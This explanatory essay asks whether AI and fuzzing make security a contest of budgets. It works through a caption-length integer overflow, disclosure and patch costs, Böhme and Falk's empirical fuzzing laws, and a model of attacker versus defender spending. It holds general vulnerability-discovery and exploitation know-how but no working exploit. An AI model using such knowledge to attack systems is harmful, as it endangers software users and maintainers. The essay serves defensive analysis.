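# Compute-scaled vulnerability discovery and whether cyber defense becomes a spending race

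## Bugs, exploits, patches and what a spending race would mean

Vulnerability discovery is the search for mistakes in software that let someone break a security rule, such as by reading another person's files or taking over their computer. Specialists used to do most of it by hand. Programs that try huge numbers of inputs took over part of the work years ago, and AI agents (language models that plan and carry out tasks with software tools) have taken over a good deal more since about 2024. Both kinds of automated search tend to find more with more spending on computing power, and both work equally well for a company checking its own product and a criminal trying to break into it.

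The worry is that security will become a contest of budgets. If ten times the computing power reliably finds flaws that a defender has missed, even a careful hospital or volunteer project can't defend itself against a government. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) argues that this is already the case. Whether that is right depends partly on what happens to a flaw after someone finds it, and on who pays for that.

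A bug is any mistake that makes a program misbehave. Most bugs are only annoying, but a vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a security rule. An exploit is an input or a program that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. A vulnerability with no fix is a zero-day. Once a public fix exists but some users have not installed it, the vulnerability is an N-day, where N is the number of days since the fix came out.

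### One flaw, from writing to repair

Imagine a free software library that reads photographs, maintained by one volunteer and included in thousands of other programs. A photograph may have a caption, whose length is recorded in the file. The volunteer reserves space for 256 characters and writes a check that rejects anything longer. But the check stores the recorded length in a slot that only holds numbers up to 65,535, and larger numbers wrap around to zero and continue from there. A caption with a recorded length of 65,546 therefore passes the check as a caption of 10. A later line uses the original number and copies all 65,546 characters into the space for 256, overwriting whatever the program stored next to it in memory.

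At this point, nobody has noticed the flaw or spent money on it. Such flaws can go undetected for decades. In *The day after the zero-days*, Provos (2026) recalls adding networking code to the OpenBSD operating system in November 1998 that compared two whole numbers incorrectly. Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found the mistake in 2026.

Whoever then searches for flaws pays for labor or computing. The search produces what *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) calls a candidate report, a suspicion that a flaw may exist. Sometimes an outsider pays for the search. Anthropic, for example, scans selected open-source projects on its own machines, and Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes how his project, the data-transfer tool curl, joined the scheme in the autumn of 2026.

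Suspected flaws often turn out not to be real, so someone has to show that they are. For the photo library, a file with a false caption length that crashes the program would show this. Stenberg and his colleagues confirmed five of the 45 findings from the scan of curl as vulnerabilities, or one in nine. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and the rest were not bugs at all. If the finder doesn't check a finding, the maintainer has to. For this reason, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts widely used open-source projects, tells finders in *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) to have their agents write and test a full proof. Maintainers will give low priority to reports without one.

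To take control, an attacker who has the same crash must still arrange the surplus characters so that the program follows them as instructions, and this must work reliably on machines with several layers of protection. Teams can spend months on this and get nothing. Pesoli and colleagues cite 2024 offers of $5–7 million for a working iPhone zero-day from Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits. The defender can skip most of this work, because a crash is usually enough reason to fix the bug.

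A friendly finder reports the bug privately to the maintainer, who by custom gets a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to publish a fix before the finder makes the details public. Keeping the report secret adds work. *Rules of security* (Open Source Security, 2026) guesses, admittedly without data, that a confidential report takes ten times the effort of an ordinary bug. Large companies also pay finders, and Google's reward programme paid out more than $17 million in 2025. Volunteer maintainers have no such fund. Valsorda (2026), a former head of security for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that secrecy is now less useful than it was, since attackers can run the same models and find the same flaw without seeing the report.

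The patch may be one line that makes the slot for the number bigger. The volunteer still has to understand the problem, check that the change breaks nothing and put out a release, often on nights and weekends. A patch can also stop the known exploit without removing the flaw. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack and repair the same programs. Another exploit succeeded in 92 (18%) of the 524 testing periods in which the first exploit no longer worked and nobody had since changed the software. Some of those periods fell in the middle of a repair, so 18% is not a failure rate for finished patches, but it is a good reason to test a fix with more than the one file that prompted it.

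The last step is installation, and its cost falls on everyone who uses the library. Publishing the fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so the zero-day becomes an N-day and those who are slow to install the fix become the targets. *SoK*, a survey of AI in vulnerability research (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), cites a finding that large organisations can take more than six months to install a patch on 90% of their users' machines.

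Pesoli and colleagues add up the defender's costs, up to the release of a fix, like this:

cost per accepted fix = (G + V + R + T) / (N × s)

G is the cost of producing candidate reports, V the cost of checking them, R the cost of preparing the repair, and T the cost of sorting, reviewing and shipping it. N is the number of candidates, and s is the share that are genuine. Computing power makes up most of G. The other costs have so far been mostly people's time and would remain even if the search were free, so a race in computing budgets concerns only one part of the total cost.

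### Random trial, reasoning and proof

A fuzzer searches for bugs by changing random bytes in a few valid photographs, feeding the results to the library one after another and watching for crashes. Most modern fuzzers also record which parts of the program each file reached, and make further changes to the files that reached new parts. If the caption length is a random number up to about four billion, roughly one in 255 lengths will pass the volunteer's check and overrun the space, so a fuzzer that reaches this code finds the flaw almost at once.

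Now suppose the library first computes a checksum, a 32-bit number, from the rest of the file and rejects the file if the result doesn't match the checksum stored in it. A randomly altered file passes about once in 4.3 billion tries, and the fuzzer needs something like a trillion files. An engineer can switch the checksum off for the test, but only if they know it is there. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, says fuzzers have covered little of many critical programs because of this kind of set-up work.

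In AI code review, the model finds bugs by reasoning about the source code. It picks out the slot that is too small and follows the number to the line that does the copying. The checksum hardly matters, because the model doesn't have to stumble on a file that passes it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, writes in *The zero-days are numbered* that elite human researchers had long read code this way to find bugs that fuzzers miss, and that Mythos Preview was their equal. The model's reasoning can be wrong, though, so someone still has to confirm the bug by running the program on a file that should trigger it.

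Formal verification proves that a program meets a specification for all inputs. An engineer writes the specification, for example that the library never writes past the space reserved for a caption, and a proof checker accepts only an argument that covers every possible length. No such argument exists for the volunteer's code, because the code fails at a length of 65,546 and at many other lengths. Once the volunteer corrects the code, the proof can succeed, and then no amount of searching will find this overflow. Somebody has to pay for the specification and the proof, and the guarantee covers only what the specification mentions.

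### Three questions in one

Whether security becomes a spending race is three questions, and the answers can come apart.

If each further bug costs more to find than the last, a tenfold budget buys less than ten times the bugs. The return also depends on whether the money goes to more runs or a better model. Antirez, the creator of the Redis database, argues that repeated runs of one model over the same code eventually run out of new paths to try, after which only a better model will find more bugs. If so, an attacker with a better model could find bugs that an attacker running the older model ten times as often would miss.

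Even if the cost of finding bugs rises steeply, the defender may still need to match the attacker's spending, because a richer attacker might find only two bugs that the defender missed, and two are enough to break in. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) measures the balance as the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that gives the attacker a chosen level of success. If a defender spends $1 million and the attacker needs $3 million for an even chance of getting in, the ratio is one to three. That ratio may change when the defender spends $10 million.

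The last question is whether any software has a point past which more spending gains the attacker nothing. For years Mozilla had the more modest goal of making exploits so expensive that only organisations with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. Meeting that goal would still leave software open to the richest attackers.

### What favours each side

Defenders have to cover every way into a system because an attacker needs only one. Attackers also choose when and where to strike. They can hold a flaw until the right target appears, or they can spend nothing on search, wait for a published patch and attack whoever is slow to install it. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, expects them to concentrate on old software that defenders can't reliably patch, and *Vulnerabilities and exploits* notes that they already look where they know nobody has run a fuzzer.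 Attackers don't have to use a software flaw at all, so a defender could win the race over bugs and still be breached. Pesoli and colleagues stress that attackers take the cheapest reliable path, which is often a stolen password.

The defender has the source code and access to the people who wrote it. For open-source software, the attacker can read the code too, so this advantage shrinks to knowing what the code is supposed to do. Even so, Lbath and colleagues read the public records of 2026 as a sign that code owners have gained the most from AI discovery so far. The defender can also search for flaws before release, when no users are exposed and none have to install a patch.

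A fix protects every user against every attacker, including those who found the flaw years ago and built an expensive exploit on it. Schneier (2014) made this point in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, about governments that keep flaws secret for their own use. Sometimes one change removes a whole family of flaws. In *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, Gaynor recalls an old program in which every database query was open to attack. His team wrote one safe function, moved all the queries to it and banned the alternatives, removing thousands of vulnerabilities in a week or two. Layered defenses also help. Firefox runs each website in an isolated process, so an attacker usually has to combine a bug in the code that draws the page with a bug in the isolation.

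Breunig points out that companies relying on the same open-source library can also pool their money to search it for vulnerabilities, and together may spend more than any of them could alone, though a popular library is also a more valuable target.

Most of these advantages help defenders only once someone writes the fix and users install it. Schneier (2026) sets the same condition in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, though he otherwise agrees that the technology favours defenders. The attacker's advantages don't depend on either step, which matters a good deal for an understaffed defender.

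### A stock that runs out, or one that never does

Schneier argued in a 2014 essay that the value of fixing vulnerabilities depends on whether they are sparse or plentiful, and these two extremes are useful for thinking about budgets.

In the sparse case, suppose a program has exactly 100 vulnerabilities and nobody adds any. The attacker can use the ones it has found that the defender hasn't found and fixed. If each side independently finds 10, they will have one in common on average, which leaves the attacker with nine. If each finds 50, the attacker is left with 25, so more spending on both sides has made things worse. At 90 each the attacker is back to nine, and at 99 each it has about one. If the defender finds all 100, the attacker has none, however much it spends. Garfinkel and Dafoe get the same rise and fall from a more careful model. They compare it to building a wall along a border.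 Attackers can go around half a wall, so the money spent closing the last gap does far more good than the money spent on the first half.

In the plentiful case, suppose there are a hundred million vulnerabilities and each side finds a thousand at random. The chance that they share even one is about 1 in 100, so the defender's thousand repairs barely affect the attacker, and ten thousand would hardly do better. This is worse for the defender than a spending race, because matching the attacker's budget doesn't help.

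A spending race also requires both sides to find bugs in roughly the same order, easy ones first. A defender who outspends the attacker has then already fixed every bug the attacker can find, while an attacker who outspends the defender always finds some that the defender hasn't reached. The evidence on how closely the two orders match is mixed. Schneier noted that Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for two years before two researchers found it independently within two days of each other. But Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that outsiders rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. That estimate dates from 2017, when people did most of the searching. Two sides running the same AI model over the same code would presumably find many more of the same bugs, which would help a defender who can run it first.

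Nobody knows which extreme real software is closer to. Gaynor calls the number of vulnerabilities in a program one of the hardest things for a security engineer to estimate. Mozilla holds that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all, provided people can still understand the code, which may stop being true as AI writes more of it. In *Approaching zero bugs?*, Stenberg (2026) looked at curl's records in April 2026 and saw no fall yet in the number of fixes, though he admits that a single project is weak evidence. Even if Mozilla is right, a finite number of bugs doesn't help a volunteer much if the last few cost more to find than the first thousand.

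## Fuzzing experiments: why each further bug costs more

Researchers have measured this rise in cost most directly for fuzzing. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) tested almost 300 open-source programs with two popular fuzzers, using more than four years of processor time. Each doubling of the search found roughly the same number of new bugs. If one machine finds ten bugs in a day and two machines find twelve, then four should find fourteen and eight should find sixteen. Finding the last two bugs would take four extra machines, as many as it took to find the first fourteen.

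### The experiments

One of the fuzzers, LibFuzzer, comes from Google. It tests a single component of a program and stops at the first crash. The other, AFL, feeds files to a whole program. Both keep the inputs that reach new code, as most modern fuzzers do. Böhme and Falk used three sets of programs:

| Programs | Fuzzer | Length of a run | Repetitions | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
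| 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 4 | Runs that crashed, code reached |
| 25 programs from Google's Fuzzer Test Suite, each with a known vulnerability | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 20 | Vulnerabilities found, code reached |
| 6 well-known programs, including the video tool ffmpeg | AFL | 96 hours (90 days for one program, libxml2) | 10 | Inputs worth keeping, code reached |

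The experiments simulated hundreds of machines by recording when each discovery happened on one machine and dividing that time by the number of machines. A crash after four hours on one machine, for example, counted as a crash after one hour on four. This treats extra machines as a single faster machine that loses no time passing information around.

### Three laws

Böhme and Falk state their results as three "empirical laws", meaning patterns in data, not theorems.

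Finding linearly more new bugs takes exponentially more machines. Across the OSS-Fuzz programs, the number of runs that crashed within 45 minutes rose by about the same amount each time the number of machines doubled, from one up to eight. A straight line fitted to crashes per doubling explained 98.8% of the variation (R²). For the amount of code reached, R² was above 99%. On the 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, it was 98.6% for one-minute searches on up to 256 machines and 97.3% for eight-minute searches on up to 32. In the eight-minute searches, 32 machines found about four more vulnerabilities than one machine, or a little under one per doubling.

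The time needed to find the same bugs again falls in proportion to the number of machines. LibFuzzer took an average of 5 hours 40 minutes on one machine to expose a set of vulnerabilities in the 25 programs, and less than a minute on 512 simulated machines. This speedup follows from the simulation's assumption that machines cooperate perfectly. The simulation divides every time by the number of machines, and 5 hours 40 minutes divided by 512 is 40 seconds.

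The chance of finding a particular bug follows an S-shaped curve. Böhme and Falk asked how often the fuzzer would find each vulnerability in 20 seconds as the number of machines doubled repeatedly from one to 1,024. It found a flaw in the c-ares library in all 20 runs on a single machine, but never found the flaws in the harfbuzz and lcms libraries. For a typical bug between these extremes, the chance stays near zero through many doublings, climbs steeply over a few, and then levels off near certainty.

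### From one bug to many

The explanation comes from ecology. A biologist trapping animals in a forest catches the common species in the first few days and the rare ones much later, if at all. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposes treating software testing the same way, with program behaviours as the species and test inputs as the trapped animals. In the simplest version, the fuzzer draws inputs at random, and each bug has a fixed chance p of being triggered by any one input.

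One input misses the bug with probability 1 − p, and n inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them hits is therefore

Q(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each input has a probability p of 1 in 1,000 of triggering a bug, a thousand inputs find it 63% of the time and two thousand find it 86% of the time. Far below a thousand inputs, doubling the number of inputs roughly doubles the chance of finding the bug. Far above a thousand, more inputs add little because the fuzzer has almost certainly found it already. The chance of finding the bug therefore follows an S-curve when plotted against the number of inputs on a logarithmic scale.

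The expected number of different bugs found is the sum of these chances over all the bugs in the program:

S(n) = Q₁(n) + Q₂(n) + Q₃(n) + …

In a hypothetical program with five bugs, one input in 1,000 triggers the most common bug, and each of the others is half as likely to be triggered as the one before. The table shows the chance of finding each bug, the expected number found, and how much the last doubling of inputs added to that number.

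| Inputs tried | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 16,000 | Expected bugs | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 1.43 | |
| 2,000 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 2.23 | 0.80 |
| 4,000 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 3.09 | 0.86 |
| 8,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 3.87 | 0.78 |
| 16,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 4.48 | 0.61 |
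| 32,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 4.85 | 0.37 |

Each row repeats the row above it, moved one column to the right, because doubling the inputs gives a bug almost exactly the chance of being found that a bug twice as common had before. The total therefore gains the new number on the left and loses the one that drops off on the right. In the second row, it gains 0.86 and loses 0.06, a net increase of 0.80. With a much longer list of bugs, the number on the left would be close to 1 and the one on the right close to 0, so each doubling would add about one bug, or about three if there were three bugs at each level of rarity.

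This number is the yield per doubling, written c. It is the expected number of new bugs each time total search effort doubles:

c = S(2n) − S(n)

If c stays constant, doubling the total search x times finds c × x more bugs, so each further bug requires multiplying the total search by 2^(1/c). That means doubling the search at c = 1, quadrupling it at c = 0.5, and increasing it by only 7% at c = 10. The required search grows exponentially with the number of bugs in all three cases, so estimating how much more search the next bug will take requires knowing c.

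Böhme and Falk checked the explanation by simulating programs with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 bugs, whose chances of being found were spread evenly over 32 successive halvings. A single bug produced the S-curve, while 1,000 bugs produced a nearly straight line that rose by about 600 over twenty doublings, as expected with about 31 bugs per halving. In a 2023 talk for the series It Will Never Work in Theory, Böhme explained that at any budget the fuzzer nearly always finds some bugs and almost never finds others, and a bit more effort changes the odds only for the few in between.

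Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has stopped finding bugs on 25,000 machines, then switches to 100 times as many and finds five more. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, so c, the number of new bugs per doubling, is about 0.75. Doubling the machines again should bring another 0.75 bugs on average. If the fuzzer finds bugs independently, the chance of finding at least one is slightly better than even. Böhme and Falk put this chance at about 15% or less, apparently because they didn't multiply by the five bugs found.

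### When the yield isn't constant

The straight line does not hold if only one bug is left. While the chance of finding that bug is small, doubling the search nearly doubles it. Returns then diminish gradually as the chance rises. Doubling a search with a 39% chance of success raises the chance to 63%, and doubling again raises it to 86%.

The law also fails if all bugs are equally likely. Suppose a program has 100 bugs and each input has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering any given one. Finding the first bug takes about 10 inputs, and finding the last takes about 1,000 more, a hundredfold rise. If the number of inputs needed doubled with each bug, it would have risen more than that by the eighth. And 5,000 inputs would find about 99 of the 100 bugs. Böhme and Falk acknowledge this exception, yet they also compare fuzzing to collecting baseball cards, which they say gets harder even if all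 the cards are equally common. *How long must I test*, a programmer's blog post, objects that these two claims conflict. It argues that equally common cards can't produce an exponential rise, so the rise must come from differences in how likely the bugs are, and nobody has explained why their likelihoods should be spread out in this way. The objection to the explanation is right, but it doesn't cast doubt on the measurements.

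Böhme and Falk call the spread a power law, meaning that a few bugs are very common and a great many are very rare. The yield per doubling, c, is constant only in the narrower case where about as many bugs have chances between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 as between 1 in a million and 1 in two million. As the search goes on, the yield grows if the rarer bands contain more bugs and shrinks if they contain fewer.

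Earlier fuzzing data suggest that each doubling of the search finds more new bugs than the doubling before it. In *Empirical analysis and modeling of black-box mutational fuzzing*, Zhao and Liu (2016) traced 4,000 crashes from 60,000 fuzzing runs to 363 different bugs. They ranked each program's bugs from most to least common and fitted a formula in which the chance of finding the bug at rank i is proportional to 1/i^a. The exponent a was 2.21 for ffmpeg and 3.53 for jpegtran, an image tool. The number of bugs found then grows roughly as n^(1/a), where n is the size of the search, so each doubling adds 37% to the total for ffmpeg and 22% for jpegtran. Each new bug still takes more searching than the last, but the amount needed doesn't grow exponentially. The formula predicted the number of bugs well for five of the six programs tested.

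The two patterns are hard to tell apart over a short range. Over three doublings, a curve with either of these exponents would still fit a straight line with an R² of 98 or 99%. Most of the LibFuzzer coverage graphs cover only three doublings, from one machine to eight, so their excellent fits don't show which pattern is right. The one-minute vulnerability searches are better evidence because they cover eight doublings. Over that range, the jpegtran curve would have an R² of about 95%, whereas Böhme and Falk measured 98.6%. This favours a constant c, although the set of 25 known vulnerabilities also runs out, which could straighten a curve that would otherwise bend upwards.

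Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, concluded the opposite, that fuzzers eventually stop finding bugs. They model the rate of discovery as proportional to 1/t^b, where t is time spent searching. If b is 1, each doubling of search time yields the same number of discoveries, which corresponds to a constant c. If b is below 1, each doubling yields more than the last, and if b is above 1, total discoveries approach a ceiling. They put b at about 0.4 for people hunting bugs for rewards and at 2 to 4 for simple fuzzers, and concluded that fuzzers stop finding bugs after a few months while people continue for years. But the fuzzer figures seem to come from Zhao and Liu, since Lohn and Jackson describe the same 363 bugs and 4,000 crashes. Those exponents describe how p falls with a bug's rank, not how the discovery rate falls with time. Converted to time, a rank exponent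 of 2 to 4 gives a b of 0.5 to 0.75. With those values, fuzzers slow down more than people do, but neither stops finding bugs.

Rare bugs are also worth finding, because a bug that costs a thousand times more to find than the first may be just as dangerous. Zhao and Liu compared how often each bug caused a crash with an automatic rating of how exploitable it was, and found no strong relationship.

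### What the design left out

The biggest gap in this experiment is that it didn't observe a fuzzer finding successive vulnerabilities in the same program. LibFuzzer stops at the first crash, and the Fuzzer Test Suite counts came from 25 programs with one known flaw each. The straight line for vulnerabilities therefore shows how difficulty varies among bugs in different programs. The same is true of the crashes in the OSS-Fuzz set. Within a single program, the experiment measured how much code the fuzzer reached. This is only a stand-in for bugs found, though a reasonable one, because a fuzzer can't find a bug in code it never runs.

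Somebody had also already found all of these vulnerabilities, so the set excludes flaws too rare for anyone to have noticed. Those flaws matter most at very large budgets.

For the OSS-Fuzz programs, Böhme and Falk discarded the example files that projects supply to start a fuzzer. With those files, the fuzzer had almost nothing left to discover in many programs within minutes. They also left out programs that immediately crashed or stopped yielding new coverage. These choices produce clean graphs of the early part of a search, but a project that has saved useful inputs for years starts much further along.

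A small trial with 32 fuzzers running side by side tested the assumption that machines share information without overhead. When the fuzzers shared every useful input immediately, they reached far more code than when each kept its own. Without sharing, coverage-guided fuzzers gained little more from the extra machines than fuzzers that ignore coverage. Each doubling of the number of machines still added the same amount of code reached, but much less than with sharing. Real machines fall between these two cases, so the published yields are somewhat too high.

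AFL's results fit the law less closely than LibFuzzer's. The number of inputs worth keeping rose linearly for three of the six programs (R² above 97%) and more slowly than that for the other three. For the amount of code reached, R² was as low as 73%, and on the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines reached no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. Böhme and Falk therefore describe the law as a linear increase "or less".

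*Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) supports the overall shape. It analyzed week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 programs, which took more than a century of processor time. It plotted code reached against time, on a scale where each step multiplies the time by ten. The plot was a straight line from the start for 22 programs and after the first hour for seven more. Only one program showed a ceiling. The runs used the projects' own starting files, so the complaint about removed inputs doesn't apply to them. However, the paper shares an author with the 2020 paper, and it also measured code reached rather than bugs found.

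*UniFuzz* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a system for fuzzing on many processor cores at once and compares it with AFL on one core, giving both the same total processor time. At 128 core-hours, the parallel system had found 1.28 times as many paths through the code, on average over 12 programs. The paper attributes this to how AFL divides its effort. When AFL finds a new path by changing a file, it doubles its effort on that file. If two cores reach the same path from different files at the same moment, both files get the extra effort, so the parallel system uses its time differently, and a bit better, than AFL on one core. The paper suggests that the result might threaten the law, since splitting a search among machines should make it less efficient, but this explanation makes it less of a threat.

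Böhme and Falk's figures for AFL on a single core fit the law less well. They ran it on the font library FreeType and recorded the number of paths found after 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 hours. The five doublings added 248, 484, 903, 2,084 and 1,787 paths, but with a constant c each would have added about the same number. They consider paths a doubtful measure because AFL's count depends on the order in which it encounters them, and each figure is an average of only three runs. Still, 32 times as much search found only 3.2 times as many paths. Diminishing returns on each extra machine are well established. A constant c is a good rule of thumb over a limited range, but it can be wrong in either direction for a particular program.

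### A plateau may not be the end

In the first 96 hours of fuzzing libxml2, a library for reading XML files, the graph of code reached turned upwards instead of continuing in the expected straight line. Böhme and Falk ran AFL for 90 days, equivalent to 2,880 machines running for 45 minutes, and found two straight sections with different slopes, each with an R² above 99%. An engineer who had measured c in the early section would have underestimated how much code the fuzzer would reach in the later one.

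Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* explains why statistics can't rule out a large group of undiscovered bugs. A program might have a group of common bugs and an equally large group of bugs that are a million times rarer. Early in the search, the rare group has no visible effect, so any curve fitted to the data will level off at the size of the common group, even though half of the bugs remain. The rare ones show up only after the fuzzer has run long enough to hit a few, and there could be a third group that is rarer still.

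A flat graph can also mean that the fuzzer is stuck. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) notes that the count of unique bugs may stop rising because the fuzzer keeps returning to the same regions of a program. In the photo library, a fuzzer that can't get past the checksum will report no bugs, no matter how long someone pays to run it.

Ecologists have formulas for estimating how many species remain unseen, and several groups have tried them on fuzzing. Liyanage and colleagues tested seven, and on real programs the fuzzers exceeded the maximum that each one predicted. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) gives two reasons to distrust such estimates. It isn't always clear whether two crashes come from the same flaw, and the methods assume independent samples, which fuzzers don't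 provide. A coverage-guided fuzzer's later inputs depend on what it has already found, a problem that Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues call adaptive bias.

Knowing the shape of the spread doesn't help much either. *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) compared six statistical distributions on seven programs. Zipf–Mandelbrot, a relative of the power law, fitted best, which agrees with Böhme and Falk's account of why returns diminish. But it predicted the total reachable code no more accurately than methods that assume no shape. So an engineer can measure c over the past few doublings, but can't use it to work out how many bugs are left.

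### Building a better fuzzer

When Böhme and Falk asked security researchers on Twitter about the laws, several replied that the answer is to improve the fuzzer rather than add machines. Cornelius Aschermann pointed out that how hard a bug is to find depends on the fuzzer. For example, a fuzzer that knows the grammar of a file format can reach more code with a fraction of the computing power. Böhme and Falk agree, and their laws all assume that the fuzzer stays the same.

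Böhme's talk gives a small example of how much this can matter. A program crashes only if it receives the four characters "bad!", which it checks one at a time. A fuzzer that generates four random characters needs about 4.3 billion tries. A fuzzer that saves any input that reaches a new check, then changes it further, needs about 10,000. This improvement is equivalent to almost 19 doublings of the number of machines. Choosing better which saved input to change next reduces the tries to about 4,000. This method works only if a partly correct input gets further through the program than a wrong one. It wouldn't help with the checksum in the photo library, which the program compares all at once.

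On real software the gains are smaller but still large. AFLFast, a modified AFL presented in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing As Markov Chain* (2016), found six previously unreported vulnerabilities seven times faster than AFL did, and in 24 hours it found three more that AFL missed. A sevenfold speedup equals 2.8 doublings, so AFLFast should find about 2.8 × c more bugs on the same budget, which moves the line up without making it steeper.

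Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of only about 15% from several redesigned versions of AFL. Percentages like this can understate the benefit, because if the flattening holds, even a small increase in the code reached within a fixed time may equal the gain from doubling the number of machines several times. Böhme and Falk therefore recommend comparing fuzzers by how long they take to reach the same result.

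A new fuzzer can also change which bugs are rare. Microsoft's post suggests that the spread of p depends more on the fuzzer than on the product. A team may run a sophisticated fuzzer for millions of rounds until it finds nothing more, and then someone with five lines of Python finds many good bugs the next day. If that is typical, twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more bugs than one fuzzer running for a year. Something similar seems to hold outside ordinary fuzzing. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) reports that, in tests on Google's V8 JavaScript engine with a fixed budget of $1,000, an AI agent that started from past bugs found more new ones than an agent without them.

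Hamelin, in *Preprint survey*, a blog review of the 2020 paper, accepts that smarter fuzzers can get past the exponential cost but calls the effort a "losing arms race". Each improvement exposes a new set of bugs, but once the new fuzzer has found the easy ones, the cost of the next bug climbs again. This seems right for any one improvement. How often improvements arrive is an open question, and it matters because a team that gets a much better tool every year may never spend long where costs rise steeply. Money alone doesn't secure such frequent improvements, and a good free fuzzer helps volunteers as well as governments.

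### Software that keeps changing

Böhme and Falk did not patch or otherwise change the programs between runs. Real projects fix the bugs that a fuzzer finds and add new code every week, so new bugs that are easy to find keep appearing.

In *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025) used records of 1.12 million OSS-Fuzz sessions on 878 projects to calculate the share of projects that had a bug in each successive session. OSS-Fuzz usually fuzzes each project once a day, for about ten minutes by default. The share was 36% in the first session and 20% in the second. It fell below 5% by the 26th and then stayed at a median of about 2.2% for more than two thousand sessions.

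If the program were fixed and c were constant, the rate of finding bugs would fall much faster. Going from one session to two is a doubling, so if that doubling brought bugs in 20% of projects, session 26 should bring them in about 1.1% and session 1,000 in about 0.03%. The real rate was many times higher, probably because the code kept changing. Shirai and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhu and colleagues in which 77% of fuzzing bugs came from recent changes. Shirai and colleagues' own figures also fit this explanation. The share of the code that the fuzzer reached fell in 28% of the sessions that found a bug, against 18% of those that didn't, and a drop usually means that developers have just added a lot of new code.

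The fuzzers that OSS-Fuzz uses seem much closer to exhausting what they can find in old code. Liyanage and colleagues compared OSS-Fuzz reports for 138 programs with those from five months earlier and found that 72% of the programs had gained no coverage.

Bugs in software that nobody has fuzzed take little computing time to find. *Fuzzing at Scale* (2024) describes a three-day search of programs from Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. Two fuzzers, each running on 30 processors, found 4,908 bugs in 675 programs, and the count was still climbing when the search ended. Each bug took less than an hour of one processor's time on average, though many of the bugs may have no security importance. A researcher on Twitter told Böhme and Falk that fuzzing everything a little is probably a lucrative way to find the easy bugs. Even a maintainer with very little money can afford a little fuzzing.

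Microsoft's post recommends fuzzing until finding and handling the next bug costs more than dealing with a vulnerability that outsiders know about, multiplied by the chance that they will find it. With c = 1, a company that has spent $10,000 on machine time should expect to pay about another $10,000 for the next bug, and one that has spent $1 million should expect to pay about another $1 million. An attacker's stopping point depends on how much a working exploit is worth to them.

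## Theory: a defender facing an attacker who spends more

Each further bug costs more to find, which slows attackers as well as defenders. An attacker also has to search software after the defender has removed the easy bugs. How much this helps a defender with less money depends on the two budgets. Böhme and Falk give one example of such a contest but no general formula. The formula below extends their law and is not a result they published.

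### Two budgets, one program

Suppose a defender tests a program with n inputs and fixes every bug that turns up. An attacker then runs the same fuzzer from scratch on the repaired program, with m inputs. If each input has a probability p of triggering a particular bug, the defender misses it with probability (1 − p)^n, and the attacker finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. The chance of both is

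(1 − p)^n × (1 − (1 − p)^m) = (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(n + m)

Adding this up over all the bugs gives S(n + m) − S(n), where S is the expected number of bugs found. The attacker can therefore expect as many bugs as the defender would have found by carrying on for another m inputs. If the yield per doubling, c, is constant, this comes to

attacker's expected bugs = c × log₂(1 + m/n)

Only the ratio of the budgets matters. If both sides double their spending, the attacker's prospects stay the same.

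Böhme and Falk's hypothetical Google example implies c = 0.75. At that value, an attacker who matches the defender's spending can expect to find 0.75 bugs, and one who spends 100 times as much can expect to find 5. The defender has to spend about ten times as much as the attacker to keep the expected number down to 0.1. The attacker's chance of finding at least one bug is then just under 10%, compared with about 53% at equal spending and over 99% when the attacker spends 100 times as much. Rising costs make a sixth bug expensive for the attacker, but they don't by themselves protect a defender who spends less, because one bug may be enough.

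With c = 0.015, the hundredfold attacker expects only 0.1 bugs. In general, an attacker needs 2^(0.1/c) − 1 times the defender's budget to reach that expectation:

| Yield per doubling, c | Attacker's budget for 0.1 expected bugs, as a multiple of the defender's |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.03 | 9 |
| 0.015 | 101 |
| 0.01 | 1,023 |

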